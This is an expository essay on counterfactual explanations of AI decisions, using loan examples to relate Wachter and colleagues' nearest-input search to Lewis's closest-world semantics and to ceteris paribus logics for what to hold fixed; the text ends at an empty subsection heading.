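# What to hold fixed in counterfactual explanations of AI decisions: ceteris paribus logic and its limits

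## Counterfactual explanations and the logic of closest worlds

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes how the input would have had to differ for the system to decide otherwise. In the stock example, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. She now knows one thing the decision depended on without having to learn how the model works, which would be hopeless for a large neural network. She can contest the refusal if the bank has her income wrong, or aim for the higher income if the bank has it right.

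The sentence is only about her income, but it could hardly be true unless much else stayed the same, such as the sum she asked for, her other debts, and the bank's lending rule. Speakers usually leave this assumption unstated. It is traditionally called *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal", and the difficulty is deciding which other things to hold fixed.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman met this difficulty in 1947, using the example of a match that nobody strikes. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only given oxygen, a dry match, not much wind, and other conditions, with no obvious end to the list. We cannot hold every actual fact fixed except the striking, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), Goodman proposed to keep only the facts "cotenable"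 with the striking. Defining those as the facts that would still obtain if someone struck the match is circular, since it explains one counterfactual by means of others. The same problem arises with the loan, because the refusal is one of the actual facts, and nobody who utters the bank's sentence means to hold it fixed.

### Searching for the nearest accepted input

The usual method for producing such explanations goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who wrote *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* with the European Union's data protection law in mind. Their definition states the ceteris paribus assumption explicitly: a score p came out because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had had other values, "and all other variables had remained constant", the score would have been p′. The other inputs are held fixed while the model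 recomputes the output, so the refusal is not one of the fixed facts.

To find the new values, Wachter and colleagues look for an input that makes the following quantity small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The applicant's actual input is x, a list of numbers, and x′ is a candidate replacement. The trained model is f, so f(x′) is its output for the candidate, and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first term is the squared difference between f(x′) and y′. The second, d(x, x′), measures how far the candidate is from the actual input. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. The search uses the same optimisation software that adjusts a model's weights to fit the data during training, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead. It finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Because the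 search can get stuck in a local minimum, Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as additional explanations.

For the distance they suggested, as a sensible first choice,

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features, which are input variables such as income or age. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median of each person's distance from the feature's median in the data. If it is £8,000 for income and ten years for age, an extra £16,000 of income adds 2 to the distance, as much as twenty years of age. The more a feature varies from person to person, the less a given change in it adds to the distance. The median absolute deviation is less sensitive to a few extreme cases than the standard deviation, and adding up absolute differences tends to produce answers in which most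 features stay the same, which makes them easier to explain in a readable sentence.

The paper takes its vocabulary from philosophy. It describes the notion of a "closest possible world" as implicit in its definition, and glosses it as "the smallest change to the world" that brings about the desired outcome. According to the paper, several different "close possible worlds" may help an applicant more than the single closest one. It also describes its approach as closer in execution to Judea Pearl's "mini-surgeries", which alter individual variables in a system of equations, than to the work of David Lewis. The paper therefore uses Lewis's phrase without adopting his theory, but the theory is still the best place to find out what the phrase commits one to.

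### Lewis's spheres

Lewis set out the theory in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. A possible world is a complete way things could be. Lewis takes one world as the actual one and orders the rest by how similar they are to it. A sphere is the set of all worlds that are similar to the actual world to at least a given degree. Spheres are nested, so lowering the required degree of similarity gives a sphere that contains everything in the previous one and usually more. The innermost sphere contains only the actual world, because Lewis requires the actual world to be closer to itself than any other world is, a requirement called centering.

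"If A were the case, B would be the case" is then true under either of two conditions:

- no sphere contains a world where A holds (an A-world, for short);
- some sphere contains at least one A-world, and B holds at every A-world in that sphere.

The first covers impossible suppositions, so any counterfactual that begins "If the applicant's income were both above £50,000 and below £40,000" is true. The second requires only one suitable sphere, so A-worlds farther out where B fails do not count against the sentence. When there are closest A-worlds, the second condition is met if B holds at all of them, and only then. Lewis preferred the wording with spheres because he did not want to assume that closest A-worlds always exist. Centering means that a counterfactual with a true "if" part is true exactly when its "then" part is true. For example, "If your income were £30,000, the model would refuse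 you" is true of someone who earns £30,000 and whom the model refused.

Robert Stalnaker had published a similar account in 1968, and William Todd had stated the basic idea in 1964, when he wrote of a hypothetical world "as much like the actual one as possible". Unlike Lewis, Stalnaker allows no ties, so every possible A has exactly one closest A-world, and either "if A, B" or "if A, not B" is always true. For example, if nobody ever flips a fair coin, Stalnaker's account implies that either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" is true, though nobody may be able to say which. Lewis lets the heads-world and the tails-world tie, and then both sentences are false.

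Chang (2020), in *Can Counterfactuals Provide AI Explainability?*, treats each altered input as an incomplete description of a possible world, and running the model on it as a way of finding out what happens there. Lewis starts with a supposition and asks what holds at the nearest worlds where it is true, whereas the search starts with a desired output and looks for the nearest input that produces it. The results still agree. Suppose the search returns an x′ that differs from the applicant's input only in an income of £45,000. Any other input with that income makes the same change to income and at least one other change, so it is farther away under the distance above. So x′ is the closest world where she earns £45,000, and because the model accepts her there, the bank's sentence is true by Lewis's condition. If the model also accepts her at £60,000, then "had you earned £60,000, you would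 have got the loan" is also true. Choosing the smallest change makes an explanation more useful to her, but the sentence can be true without it.

### Otto, Anna and Waldo

The spheres explain why adding a condition to a counterfactual can reverse its conclusion. Lewis illustrated this with three sentences about a party that can all be true together: if Otto had come, it would have been lively; if Otto and Anna had come, it would have been dreary; if Otto, Anna and Waldo had come, it would have been lively.

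Suppose that none of the three came. The innermost sphere contains only the actual world. The second adds worlds where Otto comes alone, the third adds worlds where Otto and Anna both come, and the fourth adds worlds where all three come. The first sentence is true because the second sphere is the smallest that contains any Otto-worlds, and the party is lively at every Otto-world in it. The dreary Otto-worlds farther out don't affect the result. For the second sentence, the smallest sphere containing worlds with both Otto and Anna is the third, and the party is dreary at all such worlds in it. This sphere also contains the lively worlds where Otto comes alone, but they are irrelevant because Anna is absent from them. For the third sentence, the relevant sphere is the fourth, where the party is lively at every world with all three guests.

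So adding a condition to the "if" part can make a true counterfactual false. Logicians call the inference from "if A, B" to "if A and C, B" antecedent strengthening, and on Lewis's account it is invalid. It would be valid if a counterfactual were a strict conditional, a claim about all the A-worlds in one fixed set. *Counterfactuals* (2025), a handout for a metaphysics course, explains what would follow. If the party is lively at every Otto-world in the set, it is lively at every world in the set where Otto and Anna both come, since those are Otto-worlds too. The second sentence can then be true only if the set contains no worlds where both come. But then every counterfactual that begins "if Otto and Anna had come" would be true, including one that ends "the cow would have jumped over the moon."

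The same thing happens with a loan model that accepts anyone whose income is at least 4.5 times the sum requested, and anyone with a guarantor. An applicant who earns £30,000, asks for £10,000 and has no guarantor is refused. Suppose an input is closer to hers the fewer features it changes. Changing only her income to £45,000 gives an input one change away, which the model accepts, so she would have got the loan had she earned £45,000. Had she earned £45,000 and asked for £15,000, which is two changes away, she would have been refused, because the required income would have been £67,500. Had she also had a guarantor, which makes three changes, she would have been accepted. An applicant who hears only the first of these statements may take it as a promise to anyone earning £45,000. But the statement would still be true if she later earned £45,000, asked for £15,000 and was refused again.

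Chaining counterfactual explanations together is also unsafe. Suppose that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000, and that she would have earned £45,000 if she had taken a job in London. It does not follow that she would have got the loan if she had taken the job, because the move might have led her to ask for £15,000. Stalnaker gave the example of J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It does not follow that he would have been a traitor if he had been born a Russian.

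Chang describes a case in which the pattern hides age bias from an auditor. A lending system refuses anyone who is old and also anyone with a low income, and Robert is both. If he had been younger, the system would still have refused him because of his income, so an auditor who tests only that counterfactual does not find the bias. It shows up only when the counterfactual also raises his income. Wachter and colleagues similarly warn that an explanation that leaves a person's race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part in the decision.

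Some conditions can be added to the "if" part of a true counterfactual without making it false. The bank's original sentence implies "Had you earned £45,000 and still asked for £10,000, you would have got the loan", because in the closest world where she earns £45,000, she still asks for £10,000. A ceteris paribus conditional explicitly lists such conditions.

Not everyone accepts that strengthening fails. The linguist Irene Heim noticed that the party sentences sound much worse in reverse order. After someone says that the party would have been dreary if Otto and Anna had both come, it is awkward to add that it would have been lively if Otto had come. Defenders of the strict conditional, including Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies, explain this by a shift of context. Mentioning Anna brings worlds where she came into the set under discussion, and they stay there. Defenders of Lewis's view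 have replies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved. The dispute may matter less than it seems for explanations of AI decisions, because a strict theorist still has to specify which worlds enter the set when someone mentions Anna, and one common answer is the most similar ones.

### Similar in which respects?

Lewis first answered that people judge closeness by their ordinary sense of overall similarity. That sense shifts with the topic. New York and San Francisco, for example, are similar in cost of living but not in topography. Lewis accepted this vagueness because counterfactuals are vague too. Kit Fine raised a more damaging objection in 1975. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" is a plausible claim about history. But a world where Nixon presses the button and a small electrical fault stops the launch is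 far more like ours than a world in ruins, so the claim is false if closeness means ordinary similarity. In 1979 Lewis replaced ordinary similarity with a system of weights. The original version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry compares this procedure to curve-fitting, in which one starts with the counterfactuals that seem true and finds weights that make them true. A bank has no comparable set of agreed counterfactuals to fit. It can run its model on any complete input and see the output, but that does not settle which complete input the counterfactual was about.

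The computer scientist John McCarthy gave a minimal example of this in a short draft, *Explaining Counterfactuals with Cartesian Products* (1980). In the example, f depends on x, y and z, which currently equal 1, 2 and 3. "If y were 5, f would be 7" is true if f(1, 5, 3) = 7. The same situation can also be described using the sum z′ = z + y, currently 5, in place of z. If y rises to 5 while x and z′ stay fixed, z has to drop to 0, so the sentence is now true if f(1, 5, 0) = 7. The two readings start from the same facts and differ only in which quantities count as the "other things" held equal. McCarthy concluded that such a counterfactual makes sense only relative to a preferred set of coordinates, which speaker and hearer normally share because they share a rough theory of the subject.

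A bank can record the loan an applicant requests as a sum or as a fraction of her income. The applicant asked for £10,000, a third of her income. If the bank records the sum, raising her income to £45,000 leaves her asking for £10,000, and the model accepts her. If it records the fraction, the same rise means she is asking for £15,000, and the model refuses her. Both versions change her income and hold every other recorded feature constant.

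Trying to remove the ambiguity by stating exactly what to hold fixed can leave the claim with no content if the condition is badly chosen. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, imagine a scientist, Sofia, who believes that A causes B and predicts what her colleague will see if he sets B to 5. His action makes B equal 5 but also changes A, and Sofia objects that he was supposed to leave A alone. But once "without changing the distribution of A" is added to the instruction, her prediction comes true whether A causes B or B causes A, so the experiment no longer tests her belief.

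In the search of Wachter and colleagues, the distance function does the work of Lewis's similarity, and they tested how much depends on it. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, grade-point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Then they asked what would have had to differ for the network to predict an exactly average grade, and answered the question with three distances. The first adds up plain squared differences, the second rescales the squared differences by each feature's spread, and the third is the MAD-weighted distance given above. For three of the five students they reported, all of them white both in fact and in the counterfactual, the answers were these:

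| Actual GPA and LSAT | Plain squared distance | Rescaled squared distance | MAD-weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 and 39.0 | 1.5 and 38.4 | 3.0 and 34.0 | 3.1 and 34.0 |
| 3.7 and 48.0 | −1.6 and 45.9 | 3.5 and 33.1 | 3.7 and 32.4 |
| 2.7 and 18.3 | 8.4 and 20.6 | 2.9 and 34.1 | 2.7 and 34.9 |

The network and the students are the same in every column. Under the first distance, the explanation is mostly about GPA, and two of the students would need a GPA that nobody could have. Under the third, the explanation is only about the exam. We can reject a GPA of −1.6 because we know how grades work, but Lewis's semantics does not rule it out. His truth condition needs only nested spheres with the actual student alone at the centre, and all three distances yield them. Wachter and colleagues remark that philosophers have long debated how to measure the distance between worlds without reaching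 a consensus, and they left the choice to be made case by case. Choosing a distance requires deciding in which respects the nearest world must resemble the actual one.

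## Four rules for keeping conditions unchanged

Fine's objection about Nixon's button shows that comparing possible worlds with ours in the most obvious ways can give the wrong answer. A world where a small fault stops the launch resembles ours more than a world in ruins does. By that standard, "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" is false, though Fine and Lewis agreed that it could be true.

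The same problem also arises in everyday cases. *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (Hájek, 2025) describes a traveller who arrives a minute early for an appointment after a long journey. If she had got lost, the smallest change would have been to get lost slightly and briefly, and she would still have arrived on time. But perhaps the most likely mistake on that route was to miss a turn-off and lose a lot of time, in which case it seems wrong to say that she would have been punctual. In both stories, the closest world is improbable, and it is close only because it differs so little from the actual world.

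### Lewis's four priorities

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, kept his truth condition and looked for a better ordering. He assumed that the button is in perfect working order and that the laws of nature are deterministic, so that two worlds which obey them throughout are alike either at every moment or at none. A miracle, in his sense, is an event in some other world that violates the laws of the actual one. He then compared four kinds of world where Nixon presses the button:

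- World 1 matches the actual world perfectly until shortly before the press. Then a tiny miracle happens, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain, and he presses the button. There are no more miracles, and the holocaust follows.
- World 2 contains no miracles at all. Because the laws are deterministic, it must then differ from the actual world at every moment, including the remote past.
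- World 3 begins like world 1, but a second tiny miracle makes the signal vanish on its way to the rockets. There is no holocaust. The match with the actual world is now close but imperfect, since Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, his gin bottle is emptier, and the wire is slightly warmer.
- World 4 begins like world 3, but a huge and varied miracle also removes every trace of the press, and from then on the world matches the actual one perfectly.

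Fine's objection relies on worlds like world 3. Lewis wanted world 1 to be the closest, because what happens there is what we think would have happened, and he drew a lesson from each comparison. If world 1 is closer than world 2, a long stretch of perfect match is worth a small miracle. If it is closer than world 3, an approximate match is not worth even a small miracle. If it is closer than world 4, a perfect match through the whole future is not worth a big miracle. He arranged these lessons in order of importance:

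1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match perfectly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity of particular facts, even in matters that concern us greatly.

Worlds 1 and 3 contain no big miracle and match the actual world perfectly up to the same moment, so the third priority decides between them. World 1 has one small miracle and world 3 has two, so world 1 is closer to the actual world. World 3 resembles the actual world in having no holocaust, but that similarity falls under the fourth priority and hardly counts.

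Lewis chose this order because it gives the right verdict on sentences like Fine's, and he did not claim that anyone would find it intuitive. But priorities fitted to one sentence may misjudge another, and Hájek argues that the second priority does. His example is a year, including its final midnight, in which he never clicked his fingers. If he had clicked them at some time that year, Lewis's priorities imply that he would have done so at exactly midnight on New Year's Eve, because a later click preserves a longer perfect match with the actual world. The priorities imply the same about billions of other people who did not click their fingers. Hájek adds that Lewis's own comparison of worlds 1 and 2 supports only valuing "a lot of" perfect match, not maximising it.

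### Writing the fixed conditions into the sentence

Girard and Triplett (2016), in *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning*, accept Fine's ordering and add the missing condition to the sentence. They borrow the idea from the logic of preference. Someone may prefer a raincoat to an umbrella and still prefer an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without boots. The boots distort the comparison, so we can compare only options that both include boots or both leave them out. In Fine's story, the miracle that stops the missile distorts the comparison in the same way.

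Their conditional [A, Γ]B means "if A were the case, and the statements in Γ kept their actual truth values, B would be the case". Γ (the Greek capital gamma) is the finite set of statements held fixed. A statement in Γ can be false, but then it has to stay false. If Γ is empty, [A, Γ]B is Lewis's ordinary counterfactual.

Girard and Triplett model Fine's story with four statements, which we can label "press", "launch", "miracle" and "holocaust". There are three kinds of world:

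| | Press | Launch | Miracle | Holocaust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | no | no | no | no |
| Miracle worlds | yes | no | yes | no |
| Launch worlds | yes | yes | no | yes |

Fine assumes that every miracle world is closer to the actual world than any launch world. This makes the plain counterfactual "if the button were pressed, there would be a nuclear holocaust" false.

Strict evaluation is the simplest rule for [A, Γ]B. It considers only the worlds that agree with the actual one about every member of Γ, and it counts the conditional as true exactly when B holds at all the closest A-worlds among them. Suppose Γ is {miracle}. No miracle stops a missile in the actual world, so the rule excludes the worlds where one does. In the closest remaining world where Nixon presses the button, the missile launches and there is a holocaust, so the conditional is true. Girard and Triplett therefore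 get the verdict Lewis wanted without using his priorities.

"Miracle" must refer only to a miracle that stops the missile. If it covered every miracle, holding it fixed would also exclude Lewis's world 1, which begins with a miracle in Nixon's brain. Only worlds like world 2 would remain, and their pasts differ from ours all the way back. Jonathan Bennett, in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, considers banning miracles from the closest worlds and grants that this would solve the Nixon problem. But Lewis credits Bennett with observing that counterfactuals would then be useless, because we know far too little about such altered pasts to tell which ones are true.

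Delkos and Girlando (2026) say in *A significance-based account of ceteris paribus counterfactuals* that Lewis answered Fine by adding "and no miracle occurred" to the sentence. But in his 1979 paper, as Girard and Triplett report, Lewis leaves the sentence alone and changes the ordering. Taken literally, the added words would rule out the world he favoured.

Delkos and Girlando also point out that strict evaluation amounts to adding Γ to the "if" part. For example, [press, {miracle}]holocaust is true exactly when "if Nixon had pressed the button and no miracle had stopped the missile, there would have been a holocaust" is true. The bank's sentence about £45,000 works the same way once the bank adds "and still asked for £10,000". The separate notation becomes useful when no world satisfies A while keeping all of Γ the same, because we can then relax the demand on Γ while still requiring A.

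### Fixing everything the sentence leaves out

In the Nixon case, somebody had to choose to hold the miracle fixed. Georg Henrik von Wright, an early writer on the logic of preference, had a general rule that would remove the need for that choice by holding fixed every elementary statement that does not occur in the sentence. "Press" and "holocaust" occur in the Nixon sentence, so the rule gives Γ = {miracle, launch}.

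Strict evaluation now discards any world with a miracle or a launch in it. Every world where Nixon presses the button has one or the other, so only the actual world remains, and he does not press the button there. With no worlds left in which he presses it, the conditional is vacuously true, like a claim about an applicant whose income is both above £50,000 and below £40,000. So von Wright's recipe makes the Nixon sentence true, but for a reason that would make any sentence with the same "if" part true, including "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been no holocaust."

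Girard and Triplett conclude that the statements in Γ must be independent of the "if" part, and that "miracle" and "launch" are not, because the laws of nature connect both of them with pressing the button. (Lewis had made a similar point in 1973 about kangaroos without tails.) In Girard and Triplett's model, though, the vacuity arises only when both statements are fixed. Nixon can press the button without a miracle, and he can press it without a launch, but if he presses it, at least one of the two must occur. Fixing only "miracle" makes "if press, holocaust" true. Fixing only "launch" leaves the miracle worlds, so strict evaluation makes "if press, holocaust" false and "if press, no holocaust" true. Fixing both leaves no worlds in which he presses the button, so both sentences are true.

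The recipe's result also depends on the vocabulary. If the logician had not included a separate statement about the launch, the recipe would have given {miracle}, and therefore the right answer. McCarthy's problem with coordinates arises here too, because what counts as "everything else" depends on how someone has divided up the situation.

### Keeping as much as possible

When no A-world keeps all of Γ, it is natural to keep as much of it as we can. Girard and Triplett give two rules for this. Both start with each world's agreement set, the set of members of Γ that have the same truth value in that world as in the actual world.

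Naive counting ranks a world as closer if its agreement set has more members, and uses the original ordering to break ties. With Γ = {miracle}, the launch worlds match the actual world on "miracle" and the miracle worlds don't. The launch worlds are therefore closer, and there is a holocaust at the closest world where Nixon presses the button. With Γ = {miracle, launch}, the miracle worlds also have one match, on "launch". Fine's original ordering breaks the tie, and the closest world where Nixon presses the button has no holocaust.

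Under maximal supersets, one world is closer than another when its agreement set contains everything in the other's set and something more. If the sets are identical, the original ordering decides, and if neither contains the other, the worlds are incomparable. With Γ = {miracle}, the result is the same as before. With Γ = {miracle, launch}, one kind of world keeps only "miracle" and the other keeps only "launch", so the closest miracle world and the closest launch world both count as closest. A holocaust happens in only one of them, so "there would have been a holocaust" and "there would not have been a holocaust" are both false.

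Girard and Triplett summarise the verdicts as follows:

| Conditional | Fixed set Γ | Strict evaluation | Naive counting | Maximal supersets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If press, holocaust | {miracle} | true | true | true |
| If press, holocaust | {miracle, launch} | true | false | false |
| If press, no holocaust | {miracle} | false | false | false |
| If press, no holocaust | {miracle, launch} | true | true | false |

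The rules agree wherever Γ is {miracle} because, in those cases, some A-world keeps all of Γ. Both relaxed rules then rank every such world closer than any A-world that loses part of Γ, and the original ordering decides among the worlds that keep all of it, exactly as in strict evaluation. The rules can differ only when no A-world keeps all of Γ, and in that case strict evaluation makes every conclusion true. This is why, as Girard and Triplett state, anything true under either relaxed rule is also true under strict evaluation.

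The same conflict can arise in a loan decision. An applicant earns £30,000 and asks for £10,000, a third of her income. Suppose the bank asks what would have happened if she had earned £45,000, holding both the sum and the fraction fixed. No world keeps both, so strict evaluation makes it true that the model would have accepted her and also true that it would have refused her. Under naive counting, asking for £10,000 and asking for £15,000 each keep one condition, so the answer depends on whatever ordering the bank started with. Under maximal supersets, both worlds count as closest. The model accepts her in one and refuses her in the other, so neither prediction is true. This is the most sensible of the three results, because the bank's question has two answers until somebody decides which condition to give up.

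Another weakness of naive counting is that the count depends on how we word Γ. Its members are sentences, so we can add "it is not the case that no miracle stops the missile" to {miracle, launch}. The new sentence means the same as "miracle", but the launch worlds now keep two members and the miracle worlds keep one. The verdict changes from no holocaust to a holocaust, although the worlds and their original ordering haven't changed. Maximal supersets avoids this problem because neither agreement set contains the other, with or without the extra sentence.

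*A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a whole similarity ordering from this kind of inclusion. Each world consists of a set of facts and a set of causal rules. One world is at least as close to the actual world as another if it keeps every actual rule that the other keeps and changes no fact that the other leaves unchanged. On this account, a small miracle is a minimal change to the rules.

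In one example, a video game character moves forward, moves backward or jumps, depending on which of three keys the player presses. Key 3 makes the character jump, and the player is currently pressing nothing. If the player had pressed key 3, would the character have jumped? In one possible world, the rule still holds and two facts are different, the key press and the jump, while in another only the key press is different but the rule no longer holds. Neither world is closer to the actual one, so we can say only that the character might have jumped. We can say that it would have jumped if we add to the "if" part that the rule about key 3 still holds. The example of Nixon's button has the same structure, with the wiring in place of the rule.

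Under this ordering, a true counterfactual stays true when we add an elementary statement that is actually true to its "if" part, A. Take a closest world among those where both A and the added fact hold. Any closer A-world would have to keep everything this one keeps, including the added fact, so it would be a closer world where both hold, which is impossible. The chosen world is therefore also a closest A-world, and the counterfactual's consequent holds there. The same argument works for statements that are actually false and stay false, and for causal rules. Lewis's semantics does not guarantee this. On Fine's ordering, "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been no holocaust" is true, but it becomes false when we add the actual fact that no miracle stopped the missile.

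In return, Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues have to give up one of Lewis's axioms. Suppose that if A were true, B would be true and C might be true. The axiom lets us infer that B would be true if A and C were both true. This inference requires an ordering in which any two worlds are comparable, and worlds ordered by inclusion often aren't.

### Weighing the conditions

None of the rules so far distinguishes important conditions from trivial ones. Delkos and Girlando contrast how a tossed coin lands with a law of physics. If we have to give up one of them, it should be the coin's result. A later version of Girard and Triplett's framework allows for this with a ranking, inspired by Lewis's priorities, that applies when no world can keep all of Γ. Delkos and Girlando's disagreement update instead computes each condition's importance from Lewis's spheres.

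They illustrate it with a variant of the Nixon story in which two minor technical errors, together, stop the missile. Besides the actual world there are four worlds, and each sphere adds one of them:

| World, nearest first | Press | Error 1 | Error 2 | Launch | Holocaust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | no | no | no | no | no |
| First error world | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Second error world | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
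| First launch world | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Second launch world | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

The first step is to weigh the literals, which are the elementary statements and their negations. A literal's weight is a list that gives, for each sphere from the innermost outwards, the number of newly added worlds where the literal is true. "Error 1" and "error 2" both get (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), because each is true only at the two error worlds. "Launch" gets (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The heavier of two literals is the one with the smaller number at the first place where their lists differ, since it holds at fewer worlds near the actual one. "Launch" and "error 1" first differ in the second place, where "launch" has 0 and "error 1" has 1, so "launch" is heavier. The negations of these statements are true in the actual world, so they are all lighter. "No launch", for instance, gets (1, 1, 1, 0, 0).

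The next step is to find each world's disagreement set, which contains the literals in Γ whose truth value differs between that world and the actual one. Delkos and Girlando require Γ to contain every statement together with its negation, so the disagreement set of a world where error 1 happens contains both "error 1" and "no error 1". To compare two disagreement sets, they compare the heaviest literal in each, then the next heaviest, and so on until they find a difference. If one set runs out first, it is the lighter one.

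They then rebuild the spheres around the actual world. Worlds with lighter disagreement sets go closer to the center, and worlds whose sets weigh the same keep their original order. Finally, they apply Lewis's ordinary truth condition to the new spheres.

If Γ contains the two errors and their negations, the launch worlds have empty disagreement sets. They are therefore closer to the actual world than the error worlds, and "if press, holocaust" is true. Adding "launch" and its negation to Γ reverses this result. The heaviest literal in the launch worlds' disagreement set is now "launch", and the heaviest in the error worlds' set is an error. An error is lighter than "launch", so the error worlds are closer and "if press, holocaust" is false. Naive counting would still favor the launch worlds, because they depart from the actual world on only one statement in Γ, while the error worlds depart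 on two.

The four rules compare as follows on this model (each fixed set also contains the negations):

| Conditional | Fixed set Γ | Strict evaluation | Naive counting | Maximal supersets | Disagreement update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If press, holocaust | both errors | true | true | true | true |
| If press, holocaust | both errors and launch | true | true | false | false |
| If press, no holocaust | both errors | false | false | false | false |
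| If press, no holocaust | both errors and launch | true | false | false | true |

Delkos and Girlando consider what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the button, no technical errors had occurred, and the launch had still not succeeded. They find it intuitively false that there would have been a holocaust, and they think it should be true that there would have been none. The disagreement update is the only rule in the table that gives both verdicts, but the world it selects does not fit the description. Both errors happen in that world, because the rule drops "no errors" to keep "no launch". A listener who hears "no technical errors occurred" would not expect the sentence to be about a world with two of them. The verdict that there would have been no holocaust is plausible because a missile that never leaves the ground cannot cause one, which we can see without deciding which world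 is closest.

Any error in the initial ordering also carries over to the weights. In Fine's model, with Γ containing "miracle", "launch" and their negations, the disagreement update leaves the miracle worlds closest, because "miracle" is true nearer to the actual world and is therefore lighter. If we start from Lewis's ordering, where the launch worlds are closer, "launch" is lighter and the launch worlds stay closest. In both cases, the update favors the worlds that were already closest. "Significant" here means remote in the initial ordering, and the rule cannot show that this ordering was a good one.

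The rule also still depends partly on counting worlds. Suppose the nearest A-worlds are two worlds in the same sphere. A fuse blows in one and a wire snaps in the other, and both statements are in Γ. The statements have equal weight, so the worlds tie. If a modeller now splits the fuse world in two according to the fuse's colour, "a fuse blows" is true at two worlds in that sphere and "a wire snaps" at only one. "A wire snaps" then has more weight, and the tie is broken in favour of the blown fuse, even though the fuse's colour is irrelevant to the question.

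### What the theorems settle

These rules let logicians say more directly what has to stay fixed, but they do not make the logic stronger. Any sentence that uses a fixed set can be rewritten without one, at greater length. Girard and Triplett show how to translate [A, Γ]B, under each of their three rules, into the language of VC, Lewis's logic for centered spheres. The axioms of VC together with these translations are complete, meaning they are enough to prove every sentence that is true in all the models.

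The translation can be much longer. Which members of Γ are actually true varies between models, so a sentence that works in every model must cover each combination. Strict evaluation with Γ = {miracle, launch} needs four clauses. The clause for the case where neither is actually true contains "if A were the case, with no miracle and no launch, B would be the case". Three similar clauses cover the other cases. The number of clauses doubles with every statement we add to Γ, so thirty statements need more than a billion. In any particular case we usually know which combination is actual, and strict evaluation then needs only one clause. The relaxed rules still require us to find out which parts of Γ can hold together with A.

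Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a counterfactual is true under their ordering is PSPACE-complete if the computer receives a compact description of the possible worlds instead of a complete list. This makes the problem one of the hardest that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

Delkos and Girlando likewise conclude that validity under the disagreement update coincides with validity in VC. They reach the same conclusion for VW, a weaker logic where other worlds may share the innermost sphere with the actual one. Their proof covers models with finitely many worlds. Unlike Girard and Triplett's translation, theirs depends on the model, because the weights do, so it does not supply one sentence of Lewis's language that could replace the conditional in every model.

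The approaches also differ on whether the fixed set of an outer conditional applies to a conditional inside it, as in "if she had earned more, then if she had also asked for more, the model would have refused her". Under strict evaluation it does not, but it does if we first remove the disagreeing worlds from the orderings around every world before evaluating the sentence. Girard and Triplett give a small model where these two procedures produce different verdicts. The disagreement update changes only the spheres around the world where we evaluate the outer conditional, so the inner conditional starts from its own original spheres and can have its own fixed set.

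None of these results determines which statements belong in Γ. A completeness theorem concerns the sentences that are true in every model, and the Nixon sentence is not one of them. Girard and Triplett defend {miracle} by arguing that Fine was asking whether a small miracle could interfere with Nixon's plan, not whether the missile would launch if he pressed the button, so the launch has to be free to vary. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on understanding what Fine's example was about, and the logic would equally allow {launch}.

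## A classifier's inputs as possible worlds

In the Nixon story, someone had to decide which statements the model should contain before choosing Γ. A classifier's designers have already made this choice by choosing the features. Every input gives each feature a value, and anyone who can run the classifier can find out what it decides for that input. So we can treat the inputs, each with its output, as the possible worlds, and the features as the candidates for Γ.

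Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, built a logic on this idea for classifiers whose features are all yes-or-no. A model in their logic consists of a set of states, each a possible input, and a decision function f, which gives each state one output. The set need not contain every combination of features, so a modeller can leave out inputs that describe pregnant men, for example.

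Their running example is Alice, who applies for a loan. The classifier has four features: whether the applicant is male, is employed, owns a property, and lives in the city centre. It accepts an applicant who is employed and is also either male or an owner, and it refuses everyone else. Alice is an employed woman who rents a flat in the centre, so it refuses her. These are the inputs with a central address:

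| Employed | Male | Owner | Decision | Features that differ from Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | refuse | 0 (Alice) |
| yes | yes | no | accept | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | accept | 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | accept | 2 |
| no | no | no | refuse | 1 |
| no | yes | no | refuse | 2 |
| no | no | yes | refuse | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | 3 |

Each row has a twin with an address outside the centre, which gets the same decision and differs from Alice in one more feature.

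The function f applies at all of these worlds, so two inputs with the same features always get the same decision, and no world contains a miracle. Liu and Lorini also point out that their model of a classifier has only two layers, the features and the decision, with no intermediate variable that depends on some features and influences the decision. Many disputes about causation therefore do not arise. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) contains a matching theorem that several notions of counterfactual dependence are equivalent when the features are independent of one another.

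### Keeping selected features or all the others

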